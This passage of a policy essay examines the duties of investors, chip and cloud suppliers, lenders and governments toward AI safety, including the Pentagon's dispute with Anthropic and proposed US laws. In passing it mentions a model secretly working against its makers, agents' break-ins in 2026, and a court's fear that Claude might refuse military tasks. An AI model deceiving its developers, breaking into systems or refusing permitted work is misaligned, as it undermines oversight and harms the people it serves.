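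A nun who co-filed the Microsoft proposal said 56 percent of investors other than insiders had backed a similar one at Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies. Palantir's founders hold special voting shares, so a majority of the other investors would not normally be enough to pass a proposal. Anthropic's founders could defeat a proposal in the same way.

Quieter pressure from investors has had some success. Since 2022 a coalition of investors has approached 44 technology companies that had published no principles for their use of AI, and the OECD credits it with helping to persuade 14 companies to announce some. But announcing principles takes little effort, and some of those companies might have done so anyway.

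Investors also go to court, but usually over their own losses. *Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a suit alleging that Microsoft misled investors about the success of its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI. A victory would compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price but do little for anyone harmed by an AI system.

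### Does a universal owner have a reason to care?

A large index fund or pension fund may own a small part of almost every listed company. James Hawley and Andrew Williams called such investors universal owners in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). If one company increases its profits by damaging others, a universal owner gains on its shares in that company and loses on its shares in the others. It should therefore want the company to take precautions that are worthwhile for the economy as a whole, even if the company's other shareholders do not.

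In the earlier example, a developer with $1 trillion in assets could spend $10 billion to halve a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The precaution would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $5 billion, so shareholders who owned nothing else would oppose it. But it would also save everyone else $20 billion in expected harm.

Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of the developer and 5 percent of every other listed company. Its share of the cost is $500 million, and it gets back $250 million through its stake in the developer. It comes out ahead if its other holdings save more than $250 million, which happens if more than a quarter of the $20 billion would have fallen on other listed companies. That seems likely in a disaster that shut down payment systems or power grids.

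The argument has serious gaps. A universal owner loses money from a death only if it affects share prices, and most harm to people and places that listed companies do not depend on has no such effect. Such a fund also owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and many businesses that hope to profit from AI, so its managers may want faster progress more than they fear an accident.

A fund's managers have weaker incentives than its investors to press developers on safety. If a manager spends $5 million persuading a developer to be careful, every competing fund gets the benefit without paying. In 2019 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found that the three largest index fund managers spent a tiny part of their fees on overseeing the companies they held. The universal-owner argument gives large funds a good financial reason to support safety proposals, but that incentive is too weak to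 rely on as a safeguard.

### A chip maker that sells to everyone

Nvidia's chips reach nearly every developer, often through cloud companies and server makers. Selling such a general product rarely counts as contributing to harm the buyer does with it, so Nvidia is usually only directly linked to that harm. It could become a contributor if it kept supplying a customer that it knew was repeatedly running dangerous tests without safeguards.

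Nvidia's position gives it more responsibility than most suppliers have. The OECD advises companies to focus their checks on "control points", the few businesses that a large part of an industry depends on, and gives chip makers as a possible example. Nvidia should find out who its large buyers are, look more closely at risky sales, and require resellers to do the same. It does not have to supervise every training run, since it usually cannot see them.

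Nvidia has rejected the stronger measure of building "kill switches" into chips. Its chief security officer argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit them. That risk is a good reason to be wary of remote shutdown, but it does not apply to checking customers or writing conditions into contracts.

Nvidia signed the White House accord in September. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD, a rival chip maker, attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord covers companies that develop and deploy frontier models, and all four of its layers concern a company's own models. Nvidia makes models too, so its signature matters, but it promised nothing about the customers who buy its chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence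 factories'* reports that Nvidia's chief executive made that comparison at the same event. If he is right, a promise about who may buy chips for those data centers would have mattered more.

Nvidia has used its influence mainly to oppose restrictions. It was one of 25 companies that asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also publicly opposed the plan for a federally supervised industry body. He may sincerely think these restrictions would do more harm than good, but Nvidia also sells more chips when more companies can run their own models.

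### What could each of them ask for?

The most useful demands differ from one backer to another:

| Backer | What it could demand or do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Pay in instalments that depend on monitoring internal tests; see evaluators' reports | The developer may choose another investor |
| Cloud company with shares | Require incident reports; check unusually large jobs; suspend targets during a safety pause | It competes with the developer |
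| Index fund | Support or file proposals; ask the developer to disclose who can stop a test | Founders can outvote it |
| Chip maker | Verify buyers; restrict resale; make resellers apply the same checks | It rarely sees how customers use the chips |
| Lender | Require prompt notice of serious incidents and a current audit before each payment | A harsh penalty could encourage concealment |

Lenders are used to setting conditions. Since 2003 many banks have followed the Equator Principles, under which they ask for environmental and social assessments before financing projects such as dams and mines. A loan to an AI developer could carry similar conditions, but the lender would have to be careful about what counted as a default. If it could demand repayment after any serious incident, the developer would have a strong reason not to report one. A better agreement would let the lender demand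 repayment only if the developer hid the incident or refused to fix its cause.

### Objections and replies

Fund managers have a fiduciary duty to the people whose money they invest, and may think it forbids them to put safety ahead of returns. They have some reason to worry. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas held that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to its employees' retirement plans by letting the environmental and social aims of BlackRock, an asset manager, influence how the airline ran the plans. He later found that the employees had not proved any financial loss.

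A fund manager may consider anything that threatens returns, and a developer that faces lawsuits and has to halt its training is a financial risk. A universal owner, whose holdings span the economy, can also count the damage to its other investments. But a manager needs clients' agreement to give up their money purely to protect strangers, and religious investors may find that agreement easier to get.

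Investors know much less about AI than the developers they fund. An analyst at a pension fund cannot tell whether a model is secretly working against its makers, but can ask whether anyone outside the company has checked. The OECD suggests using academic studies and independent ratings when a company discloses too little. The large cloud companies have less excuse for ignorance, since several of them build advanced models themselves.

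When a small fund refuses to join a popular funding round, its refusal may achieve little, because another investor will often provide the money. Computing suppliers are harder to replace, since only a few companies can supply enough compute, and OpenAI's recent trouble raising money suggests that investors are not always easy to replace either. An investor can also stay and insist on better monitoring, which can do some good even if its departure would have made no difference.

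Investors that agreed on common terms would be harder to replace, but they could face antitrust claims. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce output, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. A shared list of safety questions would carry much less legal risk than a joint demand that developers train fewer models.

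The most serious objection is that a few suppliers could gain a veto over who builds AI. Google could cite safety to delay Anthropic's access to machines while finishing its own competing model. A sudden shutdown could also hurt innocent customers, such as a hospital that relied on the developer's existing models. The OECD treats ending a relationship as a last resort, partly because of the damage it can do.

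Suppliers could reduce the danger by publishing their criteria in advance, giving customers notice and a chance to respond, and stopping only the risky work where possible. But a company that competes with its customer should not decide alone whether that customer may continue. A safer rule would require suppliers to report what they find to a public authority and to stop a customer's work if that authority lawfully orders it.

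## What must governments answer for?

A government can make every developer in its territory obey the same rule from the same day, whereas a cloud company can refuse one customer. This power matters most if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race even if it knew its rivals had slowed down. In the earlier example, a developer gained one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival did, so a penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice. Developers cannot easily impose such a penalty on each other, and American antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to try.

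A government that discourages private agreements and offers no public rule has therefore helped create the conditions under which developers race. It may have good reasons for not intervening, but after the break-ins of summer 2026 it cannot say it did not know of the danger. Ramos's view that the government's failure is worse than the company's seems too harsh, since people usually blame whoever starts a fire more than the official who neglected to inspect the building. But the government still has a duty to prevent further harm.

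No single government can bind every AI developer. An American law cannot stop a developer in Beijing, and the EU has little power over a foreign company that offers nothing in Europe.

### Stopping the states

The US federal government has gone beyond leaving AI alone and tried to stop states from regulating it. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an order telling a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

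The administration then helped to defeat a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. Fiefia wanted the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia has since won a state Senate seat and plans to bring the bill back.

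Technology companies have a reasonable argument for a single national rule. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, says that states could define AI products differently and that conflicting duties are especially expensive for small businesses. His group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but this depends on its assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI. The argument for uniformity works only if Congress passes a national rule. If the federal government removed the state rules first, it would be responsible for the resulting gap in regulation.

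### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments are also large customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave four American AI companies, including Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later sought access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It considered today's models too unreliable to run such weapons.

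The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

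Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and cancelled one designation and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which lets the department remove Claude from its systems. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation. The majority did not require evidence that Anthropic was hostile, but the dissenting judge would have.

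Varona reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) that Anthropic had asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. The ruling still stood on 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The department should be free to buy software elsewhere if Anthropic's terms do not suit it. But Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from other companies' business, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that its ruling would let the government punish any company that fell out of favour. They also feared that it would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

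Anthropic could afford to refuse. The $200 million contract was worth about 0.4 percent of the $47 billion in annualised revenue it announced in May, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store the day after Hegseth's announcement. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given up the two exceptions.

In June the government used a different power, its control over exports. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone until the department lifted the order 18 days later. A few months earlier, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* had argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing an earlier Mythos model. The June order suggests that Washington could at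 least have tried. The Cato Institute cites the episode as a reason to define the government's powers, since a company cannot prepare for a ban if it does not know what would trigger one.

### Chips and electricity

Governments influence how much compute developers can get, and who else can get it. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. On 16 November the department moved to tighten controls with a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries.

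The president has even influenced who runs Nvidia. Huang resigned in November during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board took him back 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors to do so, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Data centres need permits and a lot of electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect other electricity customers from some of the cost of data centres. Senator Mark Warner has proposed making data centres' tax benefits depend on their efficiency. Congress could attach safety conditions in the same way, for example by reserving a tax break for data centres whose tenants monitor their internal tests.

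### California's windfall

California benefits from AI mainly through income tax. When share prices rise, the state collects more tax from investors who sell at a profit and employees who are paid in stock. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), a forecast by the state legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, reports that income tax collections grew at twice their historical rate over the last three fiscal years. This year's revenue is running $11 billion above the June estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times article *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026).

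The surplus that the Los Angeles Times credited partly to AI investment may not last. Two days after California sued OpenAI, the analyst's office forecast a $2 billion deficit for 2027–28 and much larger ones in later years. If the stock market crashed in 2027, the deficits would exceed $30 billion a year. The state's finance department replied that revenue was still surging and that the June budget was balanced over two years when the governor signed it.

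That budget relied on money from the AI boom to delay cuts to health care, especially for undocumented immigrants, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026). Some Californians could therefore lose their health care if a rule slowed AI enough to lower share prices, which gives a governor a respectable reason to hesitate. There is no evidence that this has weakened any particular decision, and the state passed SB 53 and sued OpenAI during the boom. But the state could regulate the industry more easily if it did not need the industry's money to pay for permanent services. In November, voters allowed the state to save up to 20 percent of its general tax revenue, up from 10 percent.

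### Where federal policy stood in December 2026

Trump described the accord that six companies signed in September as "tremendous self-policing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. The evaluations of frontier models with the government under his June order are voluntary too. He may be changing his mind. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both want regulations. His AI task force has also been considering mandatory incident reports.

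Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take over in January. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main proposals:

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments | Introduced; under revision |
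| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents | Proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut systems down; let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophes | Planned |
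| Human Control Over AI Act | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist | Planned |

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model, including its use inside the company. This would fill an important gap, because most other supervision plans focus on release. But the secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the early signs of trouble at OpenAI in May might not have met that standard. The audits would be more likely to catch such signs, provided auditors could talk to staff.

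The original version of the act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, transparency and incident reports. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, published an outline of a new version on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

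Congress may pass new restrictions on chip exports first, because House leaders of both parties support adding them to the annual defence bill. A comprehensive safety law seems further off. Trump can veto one, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 1 December Fiefia and the privacy advocate Alan Butler both doubted that such a law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some legislation but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

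### Talks with China

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round that month and agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They set the next round for 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

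When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is narrower than the exception for autonomous weapons that Anthropic had wanted, but it reflects a similar worry.

The warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese developer's agents accidentally broke into an American hospital, a quick call might persuade Washington that it was not under attack. But neither government has announced a limit on training or a system of inspections, so the talks do not yet give American developers any reason to believe their Chinese rivals will slow down.

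### How the EU and China divide responsibility

The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but, as Just Security points out, does not specify how far or by what means. Developers decide this first, and regulators can challenge their decisions.

China's government is more involved before release. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Companies are legally responsible for the content their services produce. The rules deal much more with what a chatbot tells the public than with what an agent might do in a laboratory. They also exempt systems that a company has not offered to the public in China, a weakness they share with the European law.

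### The case for restraint

Governments know less about AI than developers do, which is one reason for them to hold back. Butler doubts that existing American agencies have the expertise or coordination they need. But governments can hire experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though it has no authority to order developers to fix them. Ramos thinks a slowdown would give other countries time to build similar expertise.

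Rules can also go out of date. A list of approved safeguards might be useless within a year, but a duty to report break-ins, or to name someone who can stop a test, should last much longer. Fiefia made the same objection to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Waiting also does harm. According to the Los Angeles Times column, doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969.

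The most influential objection in Washington is that regulation would help China. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent calls American labs "our shield" against foreign AI and says they must keep their "substantial lead". If that lead is substantial, the United States has room to be more careful. OpenAI cannot wait long by itself because Anthropic is so close, but if a law slowed both companies, the relevant gap in Armstrong and colleagues' model would be the American lead over China.

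Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. That lead would not justify a pause of many years, because Chinese developers may be much closer in model quality. But a requirement to monitor internal tests would use up very little of even a small lead.

A better argument for restraint is that officials may abuse their power. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government tried to punish a developer for insisting on two safeguards. This is a strong reason to define a regulator's powers in law, make it explain its decisions, and keep it separate from the departments that buy AI. Leaving developers unregulated would not remove the danger, since Hegseth and the Commerce Department acted under existing laws.

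### Do developers want rules of their own design?

Large companies can also capture a regulator, and critics see their requests for regulation as an attempt to do so. In June, OpenAI proposed that the main body overseeing AI be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the federal standards agency NIST. The Los Angeles Times column objects that almost every AI company belongs to a NIST consortium on AI standards. It compares the proposal to cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried's 2022 request for supervision by an underfunded agency instead of a more aggressive one.

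The agency needs advice from people who build models, so a company's membership in a consortium does not show that it controls the agency. Stronger evidence would be developers' power to choose the agency's staff, veto its standards or withhold records it needed. It also matters whether a company asks for rules that could hurt it. Amodei has called for an agency that could block Anthropic's own models. That is harder to dismiss as self-serving than Altman's preference for a "lighter touch", though strict rules might still favor established companies over newcomers.

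Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, objects that executives talk as if no law applied to them yet, when product liability and other old laws already do. She is right, but those laws mostly work after someone has been harmed, and they are least effective against the most severe harms.

The risk of capture affects how to design a regulator more than whether to have one. Without one, the companies write the rules anyway.

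### Licensing

Just Security proposes that governments license training runs above a certain amount of compute and have the power to halt a release if a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. Only a few companies can make the necessary chips, so governments could realistically enforce the licences. Licensing would also solve the coordination problem, at least within one country, because no developer could gain by starting early.

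A training licence that required monitoring and secure testing could cover internal tests such as the one in July, which a power to halt releases could not. But it would have the weaknesses of a compute threshold, which critics also raised against SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would also have to apply before a developer made a model's weights public.

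Political abuse is a more serious problem. An administration that blacklisted Anthropic over two contract terms could have refused it a licence. Courts might offer only limited protection, because the appeals court in Anthropic's case held that judges should resolve ambiguities in the procurement law in the government's favour when national security is involved. Congress would have to write precise conditions for refusing a licence and provide for a quick appeal.

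The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further, and its definitions may be too broad. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. Current models have done both to some extent, so the ban might cover models that companies use today, depending on how the criteria combine.

### Public ownership and funding

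A government-owned frontier developer would not have to satisfy investors. It could wait for safety work to finish and publish its safety findings without worrying about rivals. But public bodies also face deadlines. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after a contractor's engineers had warned that cold weather could damage its seals, and all seven astronauts died. The official inquiry described relentless pressure on the agency to fly more often. A public AI lab might face similar pressure if its government believed it was racing China. Such a lab might also have found it harder than Anthropic did to refuse the Pentagon.

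Owning part of a company may give a government little control over it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, but it accepted no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. A government that wanted a developer to be more careful would need the power to replace its directors, and would then have to answer for the developer's mistakes.

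Building a new public lab would be extremely expensive. Anthropic alone must pay $69.8 billion for compute and other commitments in the year to September 2027, nearly three times NASA's annual budget of about $25 billion. Public institutions can build smaller models for much less. Swiss universities trained one, the open model Apertus, on a public supercomputer and released it in September 2025, but it was well below the frontier.

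A government could pay evaluators and give university researchers enough compute to check developers' claims, all for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier lab. Those evaluators would not depend on developers for money, but they would still need a legal right to enter developers' offices and read their records.
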